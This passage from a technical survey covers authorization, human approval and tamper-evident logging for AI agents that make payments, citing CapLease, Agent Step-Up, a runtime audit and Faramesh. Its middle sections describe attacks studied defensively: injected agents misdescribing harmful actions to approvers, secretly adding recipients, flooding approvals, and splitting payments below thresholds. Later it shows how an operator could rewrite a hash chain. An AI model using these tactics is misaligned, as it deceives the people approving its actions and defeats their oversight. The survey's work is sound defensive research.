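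Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this *semantic replay*. The agent carries out one authorization more times than the treasurer allowed, using a new, valid token each time. A nonce registry wouldn't prevent this, because each new token has its own nonce. Rejecting any order identical to an earlier one wouldn't work either, because the treasurer may want to pay the same supplier the same amount twice.

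The same can happen with AP2 mandates. If a receipt gets lost, AP2 forbids the agent from signing another mandate for the purchase, because it hasn't received a rejection. If the agent signs one anyway, the new closed mandate has a new signature and a new nonce, and the credential provider isn't required to refuse it. The provider could detect the repetition by keeping a record of which open mandates the agent has already used, since both closed mandates contain a digest of the same open mandate.

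### Issued, Prepared, Committed

Xu and colleagues' remedy, a system called CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the treasurer's decision, however many tokens the agent requests. They represent the decision as an *authorization instance*:

α = (σ, eᵤ, b)

- σ is the action: the person who authorizes it, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects. Here the treasurer authorizes a payment of 40,000 euros from the city's main account to the supplier's account for invoice 1047.
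- eᵤ is the confirmation event, an identifier for the one occasion on which she approved this action.
- b is the budget, the number of times the agent may carry it out. Here b = 1.

The agent, session and task limit who may use the authorization and where, but they are not part of α, so handing the job to another agent doesn't create a new authorization. If the treasurer deliberately approves an identical payment later, that approval has a different eᵤ, so it creates a separate instance.

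A ledger stores at most one record for each pair (σ, eᵤ), with one *slot* for each permitted use. A slot is *Issued* when the agent may start the action, *Prepared* when the ledger has admitted an attempt, and *Committed* when the ledger has checked the bank's receipt. When the ledger prepares a slot, it also computes an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent's software sends with the request so that repeating the request has no second effect:

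k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool)

Here ν is the record's identifier, j is the slot number and "tool" is the name of the payment function. The sign ∥ means joining these values, and H is a hash function, so the same slot always gives the same key.

With CapLease, the payment with the lost acknowledgement goes like this:

1. The treasurer confirms the payment. The ledger creates a record with one Issued slot.
2. The agent asks to pay. The ledger changes the slot to Prepared in one indivisible step and computes k.
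3. The agent's software sends the bank the payment order with k. The bank pays and stores k with the result, but its acknowledgement gets lost.
4. The agent asks for permission again. The ledger finds the existing record for (σ, eᵤ) and returns it, without adding to the budget.
5. The slot is already Prepared, so the software sends the original order again with the same k. The bank recognises k and returns the receipt from the first payment without paying again.
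6. The ledger checks that the receipt contains k and changes the slot to Committed.

The ledger has to record the slot as Prepared before the software contacts the bank, because the software generally can't update its own records and the bank's in a single step. If it crashes in between, the Prepared slot shows that the payment may have happened.

The treasurer can cancel the payment while the slot is still Issued. Cancellation and preparation go through the same ledger, so one of them always comes first. Once the slot is Prepared, she can no longer cancel it, and recovery continues with the existing key.

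### Why the payments stay within the budget

Let N_issue be the number of slots the ledger makes available for an authorization instance, N_admit the number it admits for execution, and N_effect the number of payments the bank makes.

- N_issue ≤ b, because the ledger keeps only one record for the instance, with b slots.
- N_admit ≤ N_issue, because each slot can change from Issued to Prepared only once, even if several agents try at the same moment.
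- N_effect ≤ N_admit, because every attempt for a slot uses the same key and the bank pays only once for each key.

Together these give

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

With b = 1, the bank can pay the supplier at most once. The argument depends on several assumptions and doesn't show that the bank will pay at all.

The software has to recognise the same action in different wording, such as "40000" and "40,000.00 EUR", without treating different actions as the same. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects. With rules written for each tool, the software missed 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, or about three, down from 13.9%, and it never treated different actions as the same.

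The confirmation event also needs a stable identifier. If the approval screen crashes, shows the treasurer the same question again and gives her answer a new identifier, one decision counts as two. The ledger must never lose or reverse an entry, which rules out restoring last night's backup after a failure. The treasurer's confirmation and the ledger's records must also be impossible to forge.

The last inequality also requires the bank to honour the idempotency key and store it for as long as a retry might arrive. Otherwise, the ledger can still limit how many slots it admits, but retrying an uncertain payment may pay the supplier twice. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in a test with a service that ignored the key.

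### How often agents repeat a request

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents cause semantic replay by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

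| What happened to the first attempt | Runs in which the agent proposed it again |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The reply was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models. But every run contained an artificial failure, so the figures show how agents respond to uncertainty and don't measure how often real payments go through twice.

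An issuer that tracked only tokens rejected every attempt to reuse an old one, but it issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. Xu and colleagues also compared several kinds of control on 282 workflows. The table gives the share of workflows in which each fault got through.

| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | New token for an old approval | Same token used twice |
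|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of authority only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of use only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check and server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The SUDP protocol issues a single-use permission for one exact operation. It stopped an agent from changing the operation's details or using the same permission twice. But after a repeated request, it issued another permission for the same operation, so tying a permission to an action doesn't limit how many permissions an agent can collect.

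Xu and colleagues built the server ledger for comparison, with the same records and three states as CapLease, and it does as well in every column. CapLease gives the agent's software an authenticated copy of the authorization's terms, while the server ledger keeps the terms on the server and gives the software only a reference. Both also passed tests with simultaneous requests and lost connections. Xu and colleagues conclude that the lasting record provides the protection and that the form of the token adds none. A city that already runs a central payment database may therefore need no new kind of token. The prototype used an ordinary database with a rule against duplicate entries.

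CapLease also passed 12,000 tests in which the researchers stopped and restarted it at twelve different points. Its three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The agents' reaction to a refusal may be a bigger obstacle. On 100 tasks that included an attack, they safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan.

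### A false order carried out exactly once

CapLease runs after other software has decided that the treasurer authorized the action. Xu and colleagues used 9,584 security cases to test what happens when that software has wrong information. With correct information, no case led to an unsafe action. When they labelled outside text as having the user's authority, 9,020 cases (94.1%) did. The share was 97.1% when they described tools that change something as read-only, and 1.5% when they left out the organisation's policy.

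They deliberately introduced each error into the trusted information, so these percentages don't measure how common such errors are. But the software in Zhao and colleagues' group-chat tests may have made a similar error. If CapLease received a stranger's payment order wrongly labeled as the treasurer's, it would record the order that way, protect it against duplication and let the bank pay it once.

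Lan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their verifier, which can't stop an attacker from manipulating a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

### Proofs that don't reveal everything

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An institution could use one to show that an action satisfies its rules. For example, the city's agent could prove to a gateway that a payment complies with the spending policy without revealing the treasurer's personal limit.

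Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, developed a model of such proofs. Each proof comes with a public statement containing the agent's identifier, digests of the request and its context, an identifier for the policy, a nonce and a time. If an attacker changes any part of the statement, the proof no longer matches it.

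A copy of the proof is still as valid as the original, so the gateway accepts a proof only if three conditions hold:

the proof is valid ∧ n ∉ N ∧ t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

N is the set of nonces the gateway has already accepted, and t_min and t_max bound the permitted time window. An attacker who controls the gateway can ignore N and replay old requests, but still can't make a proof fit a different agent, request or policy.

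Recording nonces doesn't prevent semantic replay here either. If an acknowledgement is lost, the agent can compute a new proof for the same payment with a new nonce, and the gateway will accept the new proof unless the policy accounts for earlier payments. To prevent this, the gateway would also have to record the treasurer's confirmation and its budget, as CapLease does.

The method is still an early prototype. On a desktop computer, it took about 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and 309 to check it, including program startup. It doesn't yet tie a proof to the request's context, and nobody has independently audited its cryptographic code. The proof also can't show what happens after the gateway accepts it. An agent could obtain approval for the supplier's invoice and then send a different payment, so whatever carries out the payment has to compare it with the request the gateway approved.

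## Tying a person's approval to the exact action, 2018 to 2026

When a treasurer approves a payment, a screen shows her the details, her device produces a code or signature, and the bank's software moves the money. An attacker can change the details on the screen, so that she approves a payment she hasn't seen, or change the payment order after she has approved it. European banks had to guard against both attacks before anyone put AI agents in charge of payments.

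### A code for one amount and one payee

A bank customer in the European Union who pays online generally has to prove their identity with at least two elements of different kinds: something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The result is an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a further requirement for remote payments, called *dynamic linking*:

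- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- When the bank accepts a code, it must correspond to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The regulation leaves the technology open. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities, and the European Banking Authority, or EBA, has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. One way to do it is with a key, k, that the treasurer's device shares with the bank:

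code = MAC(k, amount ∥ payee ∥ nonce)

If malware replaces the supplier's account number after the payer approves, the bank recalculates the code with the new number, gets a different result and refuses the payment.

The code wouldn't help if the malware also controlled her screen, because it could display the supplier's name while requesting a code for the fraudster's account. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect what the payer sees from tampering throughout authentication. A breach of one element, such as the password, must not compromise the others, and banks have to take extra precautions if the payer uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone.

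Approval is harder to tie to a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and to the listed payees. Someone asking the EBA about the rule pointed out that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, more than anyone would check on a phone. The regulation's wording also doesn't require the code to cover each payee's share, so somebody could swap two suppliers' amounts without changing the total or the list.

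### Three valid signatures on a transaction nobody had seen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

The money was in a wallet that required signatures from at least three authorized people for every transaction. The signers managed it through a website called Safe{Wallet} and kept their signing keys on hardware wallets, small devices made for that purpose. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft in roughly these steps:

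1. The attackers got into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the website's code. The site kept working normally for everyone except Bybit.
2. A Bybit signer opened what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets.
3. When the signer approved it, the altered code sent a different transaction to the signing device. This one gave the attackers control of the wallet.
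4. The code then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves and emptied the wallet.

Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the altered code disappeared from the website two minutes after the theft, but that investigators found it in saved browser files.

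The cryptography worked, in that the right people signed, the signatures matched the transaction, and the blockchain carried out exactly what they had signed. But the screen did not show the signers the transaction they were signing. Requiring three signers added little protection because all three relied on the same website, much as the agents Doug and Mira had relied on the same Discord account.

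The signing devices could have exposed the switch. An analyst at the blockchain firm Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues blame the signers less. They could only reconstruct what the devices might have displayed, but the genuine and false requests would have looked much alike, with long strings of characters that people can't read. The most telling difference was the type of operation, and Bybit had legitimately used the same type five weeks earlier.

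They suggest a simpler wallet program, whose requests a device could display in readable form, and an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies. The service has the advantage of not relying on anyone to read carefully. Bybit had automated risk software, but it looked for suspicious withdrawals and probably didn't cover changes to another company's website.

Ordinary wallet users don't read signing requests closely either. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 of them, and 64% said they mainly trusted familiar wallets or brands. Most checked the amount (78%) and the recipient (71%), but few looked at the fields that determine what else a signature permits. In a second study, 30 people judged simulated requests. They agreed to sign a phishing request 40% of the time and a genuine login request 47% of the time.

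Qin and Duan then built a prototype that explains in a plain sentence what a request would permit, such as a named service spending up to a certain sum. In an experiment with 128 experienced users, those using the prototype identified risky requests more accurately than those using a standard wallet screen. The prototype also showed colour-coded risk warnings, so it is unclear how much the plain language contributed.

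### A genuine permission with another request attached

At Bybit, people signed something different from what they saw on their screens. A system can also carry out something other than what people authorized, even if every screen is accurate.

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes an attack on a system that used certificates as capabilities. The system signed the permission and the request as two separate documents. An adversary took a valid set of permissions and attached a different request to it.

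Suppose the payment agent holds permission P₁ for the stationery budget and P₂ for the pension fund. It sends P₁ with a signed request, R₁, to pay for some paper. If the bank checks each document's signature separately, someone can present R₁ with P₂ instead, and the pension fund pays for the paper. Both documents are genuine and unaltered, but nothing ties them together. The forgers on Innocent III's list exploited the same weakness when they moved real seals to false letters.

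The repair was one signature over both documents:

- before: sign(P), sign(R)
- after: sign(P ∥ R)

A signature over P₁ and R₁ fails the check if anyone replaces P₁ with P₂. Bucci and colleagues don't name the system or say whether the attack did any damage, so the case is useful mainly as an illustration.

### Agent Step-Up, from tool call to payment

Many agents now ask someone to approve a risky action before they take it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a preprint from the company SportsVision AI, sets two conditions for such an approval to offer protection. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the software then carries out.

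A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because the agent may be able to write there too. Moving the question to the treasurer's phone doesn't help much if the agent still writes the question, because she then approves the agent's description, which may be false.

Agent Step-Up uses a gateway on a separate machine, as Kodathala's aiAuthZ did, and adds a person's approval of the exact tool call. If the agent tries to pay a supplier 40,000 euros, for example, the person is asked to approve that specific payment.

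1. **Normalise.** The agent sends the gateway its tool call, with an explanation if it likes. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, which contains the tool, every argument with its type, all recipients, the person and session, and the expiry time. It rejects arguments that the tool's definition doesn't include. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ.
2. **Hash.** The gateway computes the digest h = H(Δ) and consults its policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier.
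3. **Show.** The treasurer opens a page that the gateway sends directly to her phone. The page displays a card that the gateway's software has made from Δ.
4. **Sign.** If she approves, her phone signs with a *passkey*, a private key that stays on her device. The signature covers h, the approval's identifier and a nonce.
5. **Run.** The agent asks again, quoting the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

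The agent can't substitute a different payment after step 4, because its second message doesn't affect what the gateway executes. Unlike aiAuthZ's authentication codes, the signature can also serve as evidence in a later dispute.

Step 3 needs the most care because an agent chooses many of the words on the card. The card's title therefore lists every recipient, including those in fields that are easy to miss. The software makes invisible characters visible and separates names the agent chose from the card's own labels. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

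The treasurer can also tick a box to allow similar actions in future. This permission expires after a set time or number of uses. It can cover any amount up to a limit, but the recipient and account are fixed.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist in a model of it. The proof that the gateway executes only what the user approved rests on three assumptions: the user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, nobody else can register the first passkey in the user's name, and the gateway's page displays the card that matches the signature it requests. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

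The third assumption failed at Bybit. A phone signs with a passkey without displaying what it is signing, so the treasurer relies on the gateway's page to show her what she is approving. Someone who altered that page could show her one card and obtain her signature for another. Agent Step-Up moves the display from the agent to the gateway, which helps if the agent is the part most likely to be deceived, but the gateway's page then has to be trustworthy.

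### An audit of ten runtimes

A *runtime* is the software that connects an agent's model to its tools and keeps track of its work. Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten runtimes handle approvals. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the language model, and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine had no approval mechanism, and two others had more than one.

Altogether they could measure binding in eight mechanisms. Three passed, one was partial and four failed.

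| Result | Mechanism | What happens to the arguments after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | OpenAI Agents SDK | It rejects a resumed task if they have changed |
| Pass | AutoGen, code approval | It runs exactly the approved code |
| Pass | Model Context Protocol SDK | They stay on the server |
| Partial | Google ADK | Only someone who can write to its stored sessions can change them |
| Fail | LangGraph | Someone who can resume the task can change them |
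| Fail | Agno | Someone who can resume the task can change them |
| Fail | Pydantic AI | Someone who supplies the message history can change them |
| Fail | CrewAI, approval before a tool call | A later add-on can change them |

Kodathala and colleagues rate the CrewAI gap as low in severity. The Agno gap was already public, but the published report covered only versions up to 3.0.9. They reproduced the gap in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

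A system can pass this test without showing the person what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server write the question that the user sees. In one test, the question was identical for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. AP2's sample approval screen has a milder form of the problem, because it shows a payee name that the merchant chose, while the mandate is tied to the payee's identifier.

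Five runtimes accepted an approval only once in normal operation but accepted it again after somebody restored an earlier state of the task. The researchers could test floods of requests in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited the requests. In five of those seven, the agent could raise 20 requests in a single step.

Based on the runtimes' programming interfaces, they judge that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned yes or no, which anyone with access to the storage could have written. This judgment comes from documentation and code, not tests.

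The audit covers what developers get by default, and a careful developer could close several of these gaps. It doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, because Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for those tools but didn't run them.

### What the trusted card changed

In simulations, an attacker who changed the arguments after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time against approvals that named only a task or session. The same attacks never succeeded against Agent Step-Up. Its design rules out these attacks, so the result mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

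The experiments with forged descriptions are more informative, because binding can't help somebody who approves the wrong action. Kodathala and colleagues took 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo and had the agent describe the harmful action as the one the user wanted. They simulated two kinds of approver.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card alone |
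|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's words if they are visible | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. For the first approver, the card stopped every attack that reached it, and the remaining 0.03 were actions that the policy allowed without approval. But this approver compares the entire card without error, which Kodathala and colleagues admit no person could do. For the second approver, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. A city that adopts such a card would benefit from leaving the explanation out.

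Some agents already send approval requests to another language model instead of a person, so the researchers tested 15 current models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. In one attack, the user wants to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly adds a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the second recipient, but refused it when they saw the card.

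The models caught 30% of all the attacks from the description and 98% from the card. Their lowest rate with the card was 88%, on attacks where the card showed a wrong but plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholders instead of real message texts. The models objected to the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals the researchers examined. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the better detection, because the models would have caught 92% of the attacks even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

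### Floods of requests and a second device

An attacker who can't disguise a harmful request can send many and hope that one is approved. Without limits on requests, this succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks differences. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

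A simple calculation shows why. If an approver wrongly accepts a harmful request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The attacker needs only one success, and with p = 0.2 and n = 3, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Limits reduce n, which lowers this chance but does not eliminate it.

Asking for the approval on a phone added no measurable benefit. A trusted card on the agent's own machine did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because that version didn't offer permission for similar actions. However, no experiment let the attacker take over the machine's display, as attackers did in the Bybit theft, so the results don't show whether a phone would help in that case. The phone also holds the key for a signature that an auditor can check, a benefit these attack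 tests couldn't measure.

Requiring approval doesn't stop actions that the policy permits without approval. In one scenario, the agent split a large payment into small ones, each below the approval threshold. This always worked unless the gateway also limited the total amount paid within a period of time.

Kodathala and colleagues did not test people. Their simulated approvers make mistakes at assumed rates, and the models' decisions are evidence only of how models behave. The researchers also wrote the defence and most of the tests. Their scripted attacker tried only one technique per scenario, and an attacker who switched techniques might succeed more often.

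### When people do the approving

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did test people, but with a different kind of card. They studied actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so an exact description of the action would reveal nothing wrong, and a signature would still bind the user to it.

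Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20 that used different screens, each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, and in two thirds of those, the problem was in earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
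| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen had a sentence explaining that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but nothing about whether this broke the user's rule.

People who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests, while 2% of attacks got past the models with Agent Step-Up's card. The two figures aren't comparable, because the models also saw the user's original request and most of the volunteers' cases depended on history. But they do give reason not to assume that people would do as well as the models did.

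The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The last screen did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. The sentence also has to be correct, and in a separate test the monitoring software that would supply it detected 107 of 120 violations.

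Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, which probably kept them alert. Someone who approves routine actions all day has less reason to look closely. One response is *agent-native* filesystems, which give users more information about what agents do to their files and more control over it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports to explain why these filesystems are needed. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

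Bucci and colleagues argue that systems should base requests for approval on an action's consequences, because people who face constant requests will grant broad permission to stop them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who grows careless as requests accumulate. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the gateway never asked for approval, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. The last two rates are close, and which was lower depended on the assumptions about fatigue.

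The European payment rule already contains a compromise of this kind. A bank may skip the authentication code for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, but it must ask for a code whenever the customer creates or changes the list.

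## Tracing an agent's action to an authority still in force, 2025 to 2026

A signed approval lets a bank or gateway check a payment before the money moves. An auditor usually starts much later, from a line on a bank statement such as 40,000 euros to a supplier, and has to trace the payment back to the agent that made it, then to the person the agent was acting for, and then to an authority that person still held at the time.

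Few organisations seem able to trace an agent's action to its authority. Surapani and colleagues cite, with the caveat "if representative", a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. In an ordinary application, a logged change can be traced to a login, and the login to a person. An agent's request may pass through a planning agent, a sub-agent and a tool, each with valid credentials, with nothing to connect the last call to the task a person set. Surapani and colleagues consider such calls more dangerous than calls without credentials, because they look legitimate.

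### What an entry has to contain

*Non-repudiation* means evidence that stops a party from credibly denying that it authorized or did something. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, mainly want researchers to prove that their published numbers came from a real computation, but they also define the property for agents. It starts with a designation, D, a rule that selects which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. For every action xₖ that D selects, the log must have an entry that ties together:

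- αₖ, the identity of the agent that performed the action
- (ιₖ, ωₖ), the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- k, the action's position in the session

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or change any of these without a verifier rejecting the log and locating the altered entry. The guarantee covers what the software logged at the time, not what a second run would produce, because a model may answer differently.

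Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no designated action can take effect before the software has committed its entry. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. The agent Ash also reported deleting a secret that was still recoverable, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

The software has to write the entry for a payment before the bank's receipt exists, so a second, linked entry has to record the result. CapLease's Prepared and Committed states serve the same purpose.

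The definition leaves out authority, so a log could satisfy it and still not show who allowed the payment. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for a national agent-identity system in China, therefore treats the link between an action and an agent separately from the link between that agent and a responsible person. The second link matters because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an agent, only the person or institution behind it.

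The two links together still don't identify the permission the agent relied on. According to Bucci and colleagues, systems tend to record authorizations and executions separately, with no cryptographic tie between them, so a reviewer can't establish that an action relied on a particular grant while it was valid. Surapani and colleagues recommend that logs include the delegation chain, its scope and period of validity, and the policy decision.

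For the treasurer's payment, a fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry 318, with the digest of entry 317 |
| Agent | Payment agent 7, with a digest of its model and tools |
| Input | Digests of invoice 1047 and of the tool call to pay the supplier 40,000 euros from the main account |
| Grant | Digest of the treasurer's signed approval of this payment, valid until 17:00 |
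| Standing | The staff register's signed answer, at 14:02:09, that she holds office and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Decision | Permitted under version 12 of the payment policy |
| Output | Entry 319, at 14:02:11, with the bank's signed receipt and the digest of entry 318 |

Keita and Homan's definition requires the position, agent, input and output. Adding the grant, standing and decision lets the auditor check the treasurer's authority as well as the agent's conduct.

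The agent's name alone would not be enough either. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent certified to write and test code that adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou argues that under existing frameworks the agent's credentials stay valid even though it can now do much more. A digest of the model and tools would reveal the change.

The record contains digests because a log of full invoices and messages would be a valuable target for thieves. But a digest helps only if somebody keeps the original. If the city deletes invoice 1047, the auditor can no longer find out what the agent read.

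### A valid signature on a misunderstood order

How hard it is to deny an entry depends on who holds the signing key. The gateway in Kodathala's aiAuthZ also holds each user's key, so it could have made an entry itself. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with one another, a kernel of trusted core software keeps the agent's private key and signs for the agent, whose own code never has the key. Anyone who denies a signed entry then has to claim that somebody compromised the kernel, and investigators can look into that claim.

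All this evidence concerns keys. Surapani and colleagues distinguish *key-holder non-repudiation*, which proves that whoever held a private key made a signature, from *intent non-repudiation*, which would prove that a person understood and intended the specific result. They consider the first reliably achievable and the second an open problem.

For a single payment, the two can come close if the treasurer signs the exact details and her screen shows them correctly. At Bybit, the signers' screens showed the wrong details.

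Now suppose the treasurer signs a broader instruction to settle the overdue invoices before Friday's audit. A planning agent asks a second agent for a list of overdue invoices. The second agent includes invoice 1047 because its due date has passed, and a third agent pays it. But the treasurer was withholding that money because half the laptops arrived broken, and she didn't consider the invoice overdue.

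Every signature in this chain is valid. The treasurer signed the goal, the planning agent signed the delegations, and the third agent signed the payment. The log can also be used to identify which agent added invoice 1047, since Keita and Homan extend their definition to groups of agents that have their own sub-agents. But it can't be used to prove that the treasurer meant to pay the invoice, because she never considered it. Each additional agent interprets the instruction again without her seeing it, and its signature covers only its own interpretation.

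Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot close this gap. They suggest narrowing it by asking a person about consequential actions or by formally proving that the final action falls within the original instruction. A proof would be difficult here because someone would first have to define "overdue" as the treasurer understood it.

Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summaries passed between agents can also keep the claim that somebody authorized an action but lose the fact that nobody verified that claim. Zhou proved that if others can't verify that an agent in the middle of a chain ran the model it declared, the end-to-end check fails for every agent after it.

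### Faramesh and the operator who keeps the log

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a working system that records decisions about agents' actions. The paper comes from the company that develops it. Faramesh sits between agents and their tools, rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. The tool should run only if it receives a permit for exactly that action. For every decision, Faramesh adds a record to its log:

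rᵢ = (i, H(Aᵢ), vᵢ, H(Sᵢ), dᵢ, tᵢ, H(rᵢ₋₁))

Here i is the record's number, Aᵢ the action, vᵢ the policy version, Sᵢ the system state used in applying the policy, dᵢ the decision and tᵢ the time. H is a hash function, and the last part links the record to the one before it in a hash chain.

The state, S, is especially useful for questions of standing. If the city includes the employment status from the staff register in S, an auditor can repeat the decision later and confirm that the policy permitted the payment. The auditor can also change the status to "dismissed" and check whether the policy would then have refused. Neither check reruns the agent's model or moves money. The auditor needs the original action, policy and state, because the log has only their digests or version numbers.

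The log records decisions but not their results. "Permit" in record 318 doesn't prove that the bank paid, so the auditor still needs the receipt.

Fatmi's tests on one workstation suggest that recording is fast, with a median of 0.71 milliseconds per decision. The evidence that nothing bypasses the log is less clear. In one set of results, every attempt to bypass Faramesh failed. But Fatmi also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 with no bypass attempts, which by his formula means that 7 in every 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. He attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the tests. That may be right, but the two results are hard to reconcile, and even seven missing payments in 10,000 matter if the log is supposed to be complete.

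Fatmi claims "tamper evidence, not tamper resistance" for the hash chain. The chain exposes an outsider who changes a single record, but an operator with control of the whole log can do more. Suppose the log has 1,000 records:

1. The operator changes the decision in record 318 from "deny" to "permit".
2. The operator calculates the new digest of record 318 and puts it in record 319.
3. This changes the digest of record 319, so the operator updates record 320, and continues to record 1,000.

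The hash function needs no secret key, so the new chain passes every check. Only someone who had saved a digest from record 318 or later before the change could show that the log was altered. The operator could also delete the last few records, show different versions to different auditors, or let an agent use a tool without going through Faramesh. Fatmi accepts that the log depends on trusted software to build and store it correctly.

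The city could therefore use such a log to investigate its agent, but the supplier would have little reason to accept it in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same objection to AWS CloudTrail, which protects cloud customers' logs with digests but relies on Amazon, the operator, to be honest.

The usual remedy is to leave digests with outside witnesses. Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, has an outside service sign the start of each session, including the rule D, so the operator can't later claim that payments didn't need entries. The service, which receives only digests, signs again at the end. Between signatures, the operator can still rewrite any record whose digest it hasn't yet sent out. If the city sends out a digest every hour, it has up to an hour to change a record.

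### Grants that outlast their reasons

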